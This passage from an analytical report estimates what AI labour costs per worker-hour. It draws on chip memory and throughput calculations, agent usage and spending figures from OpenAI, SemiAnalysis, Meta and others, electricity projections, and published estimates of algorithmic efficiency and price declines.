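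At the other extreme, Dean spread the model over ten chips with only ten copies, which raises the speed to 1,350 tokens a second. The projected speed of 230 tokens a second is in between. One arrangement that gives this speed is 1,000 groups of four chips, with 300 copies in each group. Each group fetches 12.5 TB per step at 2,880 TB a second, which gives 230 steps a second.

| Arrangement of the 4,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | H100-hours per worker-hour | Rent per worker-hour |
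|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit | 1.76 million | 45 | 0.07 | 19 cents |
| Dean's projection | 300,000 | 230 | 0.08 | 22 cents |
| Very fast copies | 4,000 | 1,350 | 1.0 | $2.80 |

The last two columns use Dean's figure for human thinking speed, 10 words (13.3 tokens) a second. The projected copies run 17 times as fast, which he rounded to 20. Dividing 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy by 20 gives about 0.07 H100-hours per worker-hour, or 19 cents.

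Dean's forecast is for hardware and a model that didn't exist when he wrote it, and it measures the hardware by arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, which he considered the better measure for inference, the same fleet equals 800,000 H100s. On that basis, a worker-hour takes about 0.15 H100-hours and costs around 40 cents.

The biggest assumption is that one token from the model is equivalent to one token of human thought. If the 2027 model instead needed the 28 to 280 tokens a second that GPT-5 used on METR's timed software tasks, a worker-hour would cost between 45 cents and $4.50, counting only the cost of arithmetic.

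Increasing the context from 20,000 to 128,000 tokens expands each copy's cache to 160 GB, slows the four-chip groups from 230 tokens a second to 54, and roughly quadruples the cost of a worker-hour. Dean's assumption about cache size was pessimistic, however. His model stores 1.25 megabytes (MB) per token, about 20 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, and a compressed design would make long contexts far cheaper.

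He also didn't check whether the chips could do the arithmetic. The 300,000 copies together process 69 million tokens a second. If the model used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, that would take 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 3.5 times the fleet's 16-bit peak. Calculating at 4 bits might close the gap, but only with utilisation of nearly 90%. The forecast is easier to believe if the model is sparse. Dean's 10 trillion is a measure of running cost, and he gave the example of a model with 20 trillion parameters in total and 2.5 trillion active. That would cut the arithmetic to a quarter, or about 22% of the 4-bit peak, excluding prefill.

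### Tokens per chip on Blackwell hardware

In May 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of how much text all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The estimate covers 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, in racks of 72. Epoch AI required that each user get at least 35 tokens a second.

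The calculation compares the total time for arithmetic with the total time for fetching data. It takes the longer of the two, because a server can process the next prompts while it waits for memory during decode. For a batch of b requests, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, a GB200 rack at peak performance needs:

arithmetic: 1.5 × b milliseconds

fetching: 869 + 0.5 × b milliseconds

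Fetching the 500 GB of parameters a thousand times, once for each output token, takes 869 milliseconds. Up to about 870 requests, fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so each extra request raises the rack's output. Above that, the arithmetic takes longer, and output levels off at about 670,000 tokens a second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the arithmetic becomes the slower step at only 130 requests.

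Epoch AI then corrected the model using 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This correction lowered the result of a fuller version of the calculation from 640,000 tokens a second per rack to 400,000. The correction is less reliable for full racks than for small systems, because the largest measured run used far fewer than 72 chips.

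The table shows Epoch AI's worldwide totals, the average per chip and the number of workers per chip at three rates of output. The lowest is human thinking speed, and the other two are the bottom and top of GPT-5's range on METR's tasks.

| Prompt length | Output tokens per second, all 3.4 million chips | Per chip | Workers per chip at 8.3 tokens/s | At 28 tokens/s | At 280 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
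| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 | 700 | 210 | 21 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 | 210 | 64 | 6 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 150 | 18 | 5 | 0.5 |

A calculation from FLOP/s alone would miss this variation. Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion FLOP per token, and a GB200 has a 4-bit peak of 10^16 FLOP/s. At 20% utilisation, and counting only the tokens the model writes, the calculation gives about 3,800 workers per chip at thinking speed, whatever the length of the prompt. That is over five times too many for short prompts and about 200 times too many for long ones.

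The next table converts the worker counts to rent, at Nebius's list price of $8.50 per hour for a B200.

| Prompt length | Rent per worker-hour at 8.3 tokens/s | At 28 tokens/s | At 280 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1 cent | 4 cents | 40 cents |
| 25,000 tokens | 4 cents | 13 cents | $1.30 |
| 128,000 tokens | 48 cents | $1.60 | $16 |

Large developers probably pay much less. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the rent for a gigawatt of computing at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. If each B200 needs 1.7 kilowatts, as Dean assumed, that is about $2 to $2.50 per chip-hour. This rate would cut every figure in the table by more than two thirds.

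Output per chip falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest prompts, mostly because the chips process more tokens for each one they generate. That number rises 14-fold, from 9 with the shortest prompts to 129 with the 128,000-token prompts. Attention accounts for the remaining factor of about three, because it takes more arithmetic per token as the context grows.

The two right-hand columns in each table may be too pessimistic, because they count every token GPT-5 used as one it wrote. If METR's counts also included the tokens GPT-5 read, a chip processing 128,000-token prompts could support 68 to 680 workers instead of 0.5 to 5, at 1 to 12 cents per worker per hour.

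METR's eight-hour research tasks avoid this ambiguity because their input and output are known separately. The agents read about 1,000 tokens a second and wrote 17. Measured by total tokens processed, a chip could support about 45 agents if their contexts averaged 25,000 tokens and about 19 if they averaged 128,000. The rent comes to 19 to 45 cents per hour of the task, including failed attempts.

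### Reusing the cache between steps

Epoch AI modelled each request as a single exchange in which a chip processes a 128,000-token prompt from scratch, writes 1,000 tokens and discards the cache. A server that keeps the cache for an agent's next step only has to process the text added since.

Most of an agent's input can be reused in this way. Tom's Hardware reported that a call-centre consultancy reviewed its coding agents' usage for September 2026 and found that 96% of the input was old conversation. Because agents can reuse so much of their input, SemiAnalysis criticised tests with fixed prompts of 8,000 tokens and spent more than $3 million building a dataset of realistic agent traffic to replace them. Epoch AI had calibrated its model on SemiAnalysis's older tests.

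Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how many agents a GB200 rack could serve if it kept every agent's cache in memory. Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 KB per token, so 128,000 tokens take up 4.5 GB. With the parameters loaded, the rack has 12.9 TB left, enough for about 2,900 agents, or 40 per chip. Bandwidth is the tighter limit. To give each agent 35 tokens a second, the rack has about 24 milliseconds to fetch the data for each agent's next token. At 30% of peak bandwidth, it can read the parameters and about 800 caches in that time. Each chip could therefore serve 11 agents, which together would write around 390 tokens a second. This estimate leaves out the arithmetic for new text, which is small if each step adds only about a thousand tokens.

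Speculative decoding can raise the output further. A small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the process repeats. Each token has the same probability as if the large model had generated it alone, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. The method is faster because the parameters and caches are fetched once for several tokens. In Erdil's model, where the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens, this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, and raises the cost per token by only 12%.

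Drafting does not speed up prefill. According to Epoch AI, the best versions triple decode output at a given batch size but improve total output by only 1.6 to 2 times when prompt processing is included. Epoch AI's worldwide figures already include this improvement. With long prompts and no cache reuse, the improvement must be small because prefill takes up nearly all the time. If the server keeps the caches, decode takes up most of the time and drafting helps much more.

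If speculative decoding tripled the 390 tokens a second, a chip would generate almost 1,200, about eight times Epoch AI's figure for long prompts. This is close to an upper bound, since checking drafts also takes arithmetic. At that rate, a chip could support 140 workers at thinking speed, at 6 cents an hour each. It could support 42 workers at GPT-5's low rate of 28 tokens a second, at 20 cents an hour each, or 4 workers at its high rate of 280, at $2 an hour each.

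An agent's cache takes up memory even while the agent is idle. An agent that waits ten minutes for a program to finish writes no tokens, but its 4.5 GB cache stays on the chip unless the server moves it to slower storage or deletes it. If the server deletes the cache, it has to process the whole prompt again when the agent resumes. Caching therefore saves the most for agents that work without long pauses.

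### Agents per chip in tests

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, introduced AA-AgentPerf, a direct test of how many agents a system can run at once. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds agents until the system can no longer meet set targets for output speed and for the delay before the first token. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives the first results, 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per H200. The implied hourly rents in late November were $10.85 for a B300 and $6.88 for an H200, so one agent cost about 19 cents an hour on the newer chip and $4.90 on the older one.

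A GB300's peak speed at 4 bits is only about 7.5 times an H200's at 8 bits, so faster arithmetic explains a small part of the 41-fold difference. Much of the rest is probably due to memory. According to Nvidia, the test used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 800 GB of the 1,130 GB in a server with eight H200s, leaving about 40 GB per chip for caches. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 TB, so the same parameters leave about 275 GB per chip.

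The gap widens for larger models. Nvidia claims that, in SemiAnalysis's tests, GB300 racks produced up to 15 times as much text per megawatt as H200 servers with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits, Kimi K3 wouldn't fit on one eight-chip H200 server. Nvidia sells the newer chips and presumably chose favourable cases, but we would expect a wider gap for larger models from the memory sizes.

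Required speed has a similar effect. Nvidia also claims that its next generation, Vera Rubin, produces up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as the GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens a second. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives an improvement per chip of only about 2.2 times on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The figures differ partly because they use different units and partly because a GB300 can serve few users at 160 tokens a second. A buyer who accepted slower agents would gain much less from the new chip.

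The index assumes 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens per request, so it is closer to agent work than Epoch AI's May model. But in a check with Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the throughput the index predicted. The cached estimate of 11 agents per GB200 could be too high by a similar factor. It could also be too low, since the GB300s in the Artificial Analysis test ran five times as many. That test used a different model, and its agents spent part of their time using tools instead of writing.

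The figure of 57.5 is the number of running agents, not human-equivalent workers. On a GB300, an agent that takes two hours to do an hour of human work costs 38 cents per worker-hour, and one that takes six minutes costs about 2 cents.

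## What working agents consumed in 2026

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI inference a day at API prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (published 6 September 2026). Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

Usage figures like these come from real jobs, so they offer an indirect check on estimates from benchmarks and chip speeds. Companies usually report spending per employee, but the cost of AI labour is the spending per worker-hour of output. Converting one to the other requires knowing what an agent costs to run for an hour and how much human work it does in that time.

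### The price of an agent-hour at OpenAI

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 agent-hours, counting eight hours of running time per workday. Dividing the mean daily spending per researcher by 24.8 would give the price of an agent-hour, but OpenAI didn't publish the mean. The price would be about $24 if the mean was $600, or about $280 if it was $7,000.

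The two percentiles do set a minimum. A tenth of the researchers used at least $7,000 each, and another four tenths used at least $600. Even if the remaining half used nothing, the mean was:

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940 a day

An agent-hour therefore cost at least $38, so $24 is too low. The true figure is probably much higher. If spending followed a lognormal distribution, which often fits skewed quantities such as incomes, the mean was about $3,800 a day and an agent-hour cost about $150. A few very heavy users could push the cost higher.

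OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an 18 November follow-up with the same main title, gave October figures of $2,400 a day for the median and $23,000 for the 90th percentile. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. The September report divided by human workdays rather than calendar days, so comparing the two figures directly gives 1.8-fold growth in two months. For people who work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, which makes the growth about 2.6-fold.

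The table compares the two months. The October prices are ranges because the spending could be per calendar day or per workday.

| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median spending per researcher per day | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Lowest possible mean | $940 | $3,260 |
| Lowest possible price per agent-hour | $38 | $51–71 |
| Price per agent-hour if spending is lognormal | $150 | $180–250 |

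The hourly cost of running an agent seems to have risen, perhaps because researchers switched to more expensive models or gave agents work that takes more tokens. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

Spending has grown fast. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, put the median at only $14 a day in late March. Emberson fitted the recent trend for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users kept up that pace in October, when the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. The median grew more slowly, from $1,500 to $2,400, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

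### Running time and finished work

OpenAI measured how long its agents ran, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the result as more than three days of research output for every day its researchers worked. An agent that watches a training run overnight can add many agent-hours, although a person might have checked the run only a few times. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. An agent that writes a program in ten minutes adds only those ten minutes, even if a person would have needed all day.

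More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI didn't report how long the interventions took, so they could have been anything from one-line corrections to an hour of debugging.

Tunguz treated the interventions as a failure rate of about 50%. He concluded that two extra shifts of machine time delivered one shift of finished work, roughly doubling a researcher's output. This misreads the statistic, which covers only tasks that succeeded, including those with interventions. His conclusion also assumes that an agent does an hour of human work for each hour it runs, which OpenAI's data don't show.

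A proper conversion, leaving out the cost of human help, would be:

cost per worker-hour = a × g / p

Here, a is the price of an agent-hour, g is the number of agent-hours spent on each human hour of a task, and p is the success rate. The formula makes the same assumptions about failures and retries as Ord's. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, up from 13% in March. OpenAI hasn't published g. If an agent-hour cost $60, a worker-hour would cost about $170 for agents that worked at human pace and $17 for agents that worked ten times as fast.

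The success rate also depended heavily on the task. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of coding tasks for inference systems, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

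OpenAI's staff surveys give another way to estimate output. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means six people with agents do as much work as ten without them. The agents would then add the work of two thirds of a person per researcher, or 5.3 worker-hours a day. At the median spending of $2,400 a day, each worker-hour costs about $450.

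A smaller poll suggests a lower price. Infobae reported that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. If the agents' work is worth at least eight hours of the engineer's, a worker-hour costs $300 or less. Both calculations use opinions and API prices, which are higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models, but they are the closest estimates of the cost per worker-hour that OpenAI's figures allow.

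### Analyst work with Claude Opus 4.7

Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) described in *AI Value Capture* how SemiAnalysis analysts used agents to turn spreadsheets into dashboards, build financial models and analyse company earnings. They compared the token cost of several such tasks with the cost of human labour, and said that tasks that once took tens of person-hours now took minutes and a few dollars of tokens.

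One reader of the comparison estimated by eye that work taking a human analyst eight hours cost $7 to $30 in tokens, or about 90 cents to $3.75 per worker-hour. At roughly $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens per workday. The comparison's description suggests that some tasks cost less, such as $5 of tokens for 20 hours of work, or 25 cents an hour.

The price of $1 per million looks low next to Opus 4.7's list prices, which are $5 for input and $25 for output. SemiAnalysis's agents read about 300 tokens for every one they wrote, and more than 90% of the input came from the cache at 50 cents per million. With exactly 90% cached, the average price is:

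(270 × $0.50 + 30 × $5 + 1 × $25) / 301 = $1.03 per million tokens

Nishball and colleagues gave an average price of $0.99, which corresponds to a cache share of about 91%. The reader's token counts are less certain than the dollar amounts because they are each task's cost divided by this average. A task that reused less text would have used fewer tokens for the same money.

About a tenth of the tokens, or 90,000 to 380,000 per worker-hour, needed full processing. That is close to the lower part of the range for GPT-5 on METR's timed tasks. If Opus 4.7 has 100 billion active parameters, which is a guess, processing these tokens takes an average of 5 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Renting H100s to do this at 20% utilisation would cost 7 to 30 cents per worker-hour, not counting the memory that holds the cached text.

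SemiAnalysis's prices also help explain OpenAI's. At $1 per million, OpenAI's minimum of $38 per agent-hour buys 38 million tokens. An agent that uses them in an hour, reading 300 tokens for each one it writes, writes about 35 tokens a second. That is close to the speeds at which Epoch AI found developers serving large models in May, so an agent that writes without pause could easily cost $38 an hour. If SemiAnalysis's agents also cost $38 an hour, they did 10 to 43 hours of analyst work per hour of running time, which fits the claim that large tasks took minutes.

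SemiAnalysis chose the examples to show how valuable its tokens were, so they probably aren't typical. Critics also object that such comparisons leave out the time experts spend checking and correcting the results. SemiAnalysis says its token spending is about 30% of employee compensation, which implies compensation of roughly $100 an hour. At that rate, one hour of checking would cost more than three times as much as the tokens for the most expensive eight-hour task.

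The amount of text in a token also varies between models. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reported a developer's tests in which Opus 4.7 split the same coding material into about a third more tokens than Opus 4.6 did. At that ratio, material that takes ten million tokens with Opus 4.7 would take about 7.5 million with Opus 4.6.

### Electricity for a billion AI workers

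One engineer revised their published model of how much electricity AI labour would use after seeing SemiAnalysis's data on the analyst tasks. The engineer had assumed that eight hours of human work would take about 140 million tokens at $5 per million. The revised figures were about 10 million tokens at $1 per million, which cut the token cost of a workday from $700 to $10.

The model estimates electricity from the token bill. Its final central values are slightly higher, at 12 million tokens and $1.40 per million, which makes $16.80 per workday. It takes 60% of that as the cost of running the model and 12% of the running cost as electricity, at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour:

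$16.80 × 0.60 × 0.12 / $0.06 = 20 kilowatt-hours per workday

A billion AI workers, each working 250 days a year, would use about 5,000 terawatt-hours annually, or 15% of the world's electricity. With the original token count and price, the same formula gives 210,000 terawatt-hours, more than six times the world's electricity use.

Even the revised estimate may be too high. Nishball and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in early 2026, so running costs were less than 30% of revenue by May. Using 30% instead of 60% would halve the estimated electricity use. The engineer's main worry, however, is that the estimate is too low, because analyst and coding tasks may be the easiest to automate, and work that needs more context or judgement could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. Benchmarks give this some support, since METR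 allowed one agent 32 million tokens per attempt and measured a time horizon of less than three hours.

### Tokens and spending per employee

SemiAnalysis used just under 5 billion tokens per employee per month, or about 240 million per workday. If all of them had been used as productively as those in its analyst examples, each employee's agents would have completed 8 to 34 days of human work each workday. A research firm could hardly have grown its output that much, so most of the tokens must have produced less value than those in the examples.

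Some of that work would never have been a paid job. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* gives the example of a literature review whose cost falls from $2,000 to $2. At the lower price, people start running a review before every project. SemiAnalysis sees anecdotal signs that new work of this kind makes up a large share of token spending. The reviews may be useful, but valuing each one at $2,000 would greatly overstate the labour the tokens replaced.

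Token counts can badly overstate how much work agents do. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and Epoch AI put its workforce at 85,000. That is about 24 million tokens per person per calendar day, or 34 million per workday, roughly what SemiAnalysis's agents needed for a day of analyst work. These figures don't mean Meta had one extra digital worker for every employee, because some employees ran up their usage on purpose. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes how an employee built a dashboard that ranked the heaviest users, and people competed for titles such as "Token Legend" by having agents do hours of research just to burn tokens. The top user used about 280 billion tokens in the 30 days, an average of 108,000 a second.

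The cost of Meta's tokens is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues estimate it at $50,000 or more per employee per year at list price, based on 70 trillion tokens a month in February. This implies about $5 per million tokens, which is Opus 4.7's price for new input. If Meta's agents reused as much text as SemiAnalysis's, the cost would be closer to $10,000 per employee per year.

Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI converted this to 5 million output tokens at Opus 4.7's prices, assuming 25 tokens of input for each token of output and 80% of the input from the cache. Input and output together come to 130 million tokens a day. But most engineers may spend well below the limit. At many of the companies Huang and colleagues interviewed, most employees spent far less than their caps.

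The table puts these figures on one scale, assuming 21 workdays a month. Meta's spending uses SemiAnalysis's average of $0.99 per million tokens.

| Users | Tokens per person per workday | Spending per person per workday | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, some engineers | up to 130 million | up to $300 | Reported limit |
| SemiAnalysis | 240 million | $240 | Average use |
| Workday and Stripe | – | $95 | Typical budget |
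| Uber | – | $71 | Cap, with exceptions |
| Meta | 34 million | $33 | Average use |
| Claude Code developers | – | $7–12 | Average use |

The last row comes from the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which puts average spending at $150 to $250 per developer per month. Only a tenth of users spend more than $30 a day. The median OpenAI researcher's usage in October was worth at least 200 times the average Claude Code bill, so OpenAI is a poor guide to what ordinary companies spend. Most companies spend far less than even Anthropic's average. Among customers of Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, the median firm spent $136 per employee per year on AI, while firms at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000 per employee.

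An employer can compare any of these bills with wages without counting tokens. Kwa and colleagues used an engineer's wage of $143.61 an hour. At that rate, Apple would recover its $300 a day if agents saved an engineer about two hours. An outside company that spent $2,400 a day per researcher would need agents to do nearly 17 hours of work a day for each researcher, which is about as much as two more engineers would do. OpenAI would need less because it doesn't pay the API price.

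## How algorithmic progress changes the requirement

Epoch AI's median of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per worker is for GPT-5 running on OpenAI's servers in 2025. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same work, and published estimates of the yearly improvement range from under 2-fold to about 60-fold. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers tracked the computing needed to train a model, while others tracked the price of a token or a finished task.

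### Tokens, FLOP per token and dollars per FLOP

The token-based formula for the cost of a worker-hour reduces to three factors:

cost per worker-hour = T × c × d

T is again the number of tokens per worker-hour, c is the FLOP per token, and d is the price of one useful FLOP. In the median case, T is 340,000 and c is about 5.3 × 10^11, so an hour of work takes 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP. Renting that much compute costs 58 cents, so d is about $3.20 per 10^18 FLOP.

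| Factor | What lowers it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per worker-hour | More concise reasoning, fewer failed attempts | Longer reasoning, harder tasks |
| FLOP per token | Smaller models of equal ability, distillation, sparse activation | Larger models, longer contexts |
| Dollars per FLOP | Cheaper chips, lower precision, better serving software | Chip shortages, faster service |

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the answers and reasoning of a large one. Sparse activation uses only some parameters for each token, which cuts Kimi K2.6's arithmetic to about a thirtieth of what using them all would take. Lower precision and better serving software let a chip do more useful operations per second without changing the number of operations needed. For example, serving software can use paged attention, which stores the KV cache in small blocks, wasting less memory and leaving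 room for more conversations on each chip.

The number of tokens a task takes and the price per token can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two ways of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million, almost nine times fewer, but the total cost fell only threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Tracking only token counts or only token prices would therefore have given a misleading picture of the change in total cost.

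The most direct evidence on FLOP per token is the number of parameters a model needs for a given ability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number the model actually has. The measure is relative because nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms. On reasoning benchmarks, density has doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly an 11-fold increase per year. At that rate, a model with 9 billion parameters could match one with 100 billion from a year earlier.

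Factual knowledge doesn't follow this trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual questions. If the density of stored facts had increased at the same rate, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. It rose by about 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The paper concluded that developers had found better ways to use parameters for language and procedures but no denser way to store facts.

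A small model may therefore replace a large one for debugging but fall short in a job that requires broad knowledge. It could look up facts it doesn't know, but that would use extra tokens. A sparse model could store those facts in parameters it seldom uses, which takes more memory but little extra arithmetic.

### Efficiency in training

Researchers have usually measured algorithmic progress by the computing power needed to train a model to a given ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. To compare models with no benchmarks in common, they assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

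They then related capability to training:

C = k × ln(F_train) + b

C is capability, F_train is the FLOP used in training and k is the capability gained from more computing. The remaining term, b, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among models that set new records for capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Holding C fixed, the training compute needed in the following year falls by a factor of:

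e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold yearly gain, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9-fold.

A December 2025 post by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, examines how quickly developers can match an ability that an earlier model already has. Its method gave yearly gains of 16-fold to 60-fold, but its author said in the comments that their overall estimate was 20-fold. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a follower can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded such distilled models, which probably explains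 some of the difference between the estimates.

Neither rate applies directly to the computing power needed to run a worker. Training FLOP is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer cuts both in the same proportion, a 6-fold reduction in training FLOP shrinks the model, and the FLOP per token, by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of 6. A 20-fold reduction shrinks them by a factor of about 4.5. A developer that expects heavy use can shrink the model further and train it on more data, giving up some of the reduction in training FLOP to use fewer FLOP per token.

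### The price of a fixed level of ability

Prices reflect everything that affects running costs, but they also include the seller's margin. Epoch AI's first study of prices tracked the price per token. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, prices at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Epoch AI has since called this weak evidence, because the price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a reasoning model uses and because developers may have trained models on the benchmark questions.

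Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used the price of completing a whole benchmark instead. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer at the time, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

The logit transformation, ln(score / (1 − score)), accounts for scores being bounded between 0 and 100%. With t in years, the price of a given score falls by a factor of e^(−β2) each year. The main results exclude models that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

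| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models, after hardware adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | no data |

The last column comes closest to measuring what algorithms contribute. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues also removed the effect of cheaper chips, which left a gain of about 3-fold a year. They did this by multiplying by 0.7, which assumes hardware prices fell 30% a year, but the trend they cite is a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives about 3.5-fold, a small difference compared with the interval of 1.5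 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond.

The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that most resembles paid work. Its estimate rests on only 13 prices, so the interval is too wide to rule out no progress. Progress also varied by score on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2-fold figure in a forecast of AI progress. It treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure, so it gives this estimate half the weight and three others a sixth each. It also treats the rate as close to the rate for pretraining, the main stage of training, although the two could differ if developers change how they divide computing between model size and training data.

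Epoch AI's newer study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), found a faster decline. It estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. This example is far from typical, since it works out at about 90-fold a year rather than 13-fold.

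The decline in prices also slowed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article on the study, reports that prices fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. That is a slowdown from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year. Dividing the slower rate by 1.3 to account for cheaper hardware leaves 3.6-fold, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for open models, although it still includes changes in sellers' margins. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the part of Epoch AI's headline chart before 2023 is extrapolated, and that the chart follows a single threshold on one multiple-choice test.

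Coding benchmarks show an even faster decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell by half about every two months, or 64-fold a year, on both Aider Polyglot and WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. A WeirdML result that cost about 60 cents per task with GPT-4 later cost 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4 was expensive for what it could do, and the comparison is weak evidence about the price of abilities that only the newest models have.

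*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline by measuring list prices across all the models on sale, not just the cheapest ones. Its regression estimates that, at a constant level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The entire fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Existing models' prices fell only about 7% a year, and half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

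An average over all models understates how much an employer could save, because a buyer can ignore the expensive ones. Even so, the price of the cheapest token from a model above the January 2025 median fell only 1.6-fold a year, and from a model in the top quarter, 2.3-fold. In a check on 56 models with usage data for 2025, prices fell 7-fold a year, or 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens people bought. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on which models and months are included.

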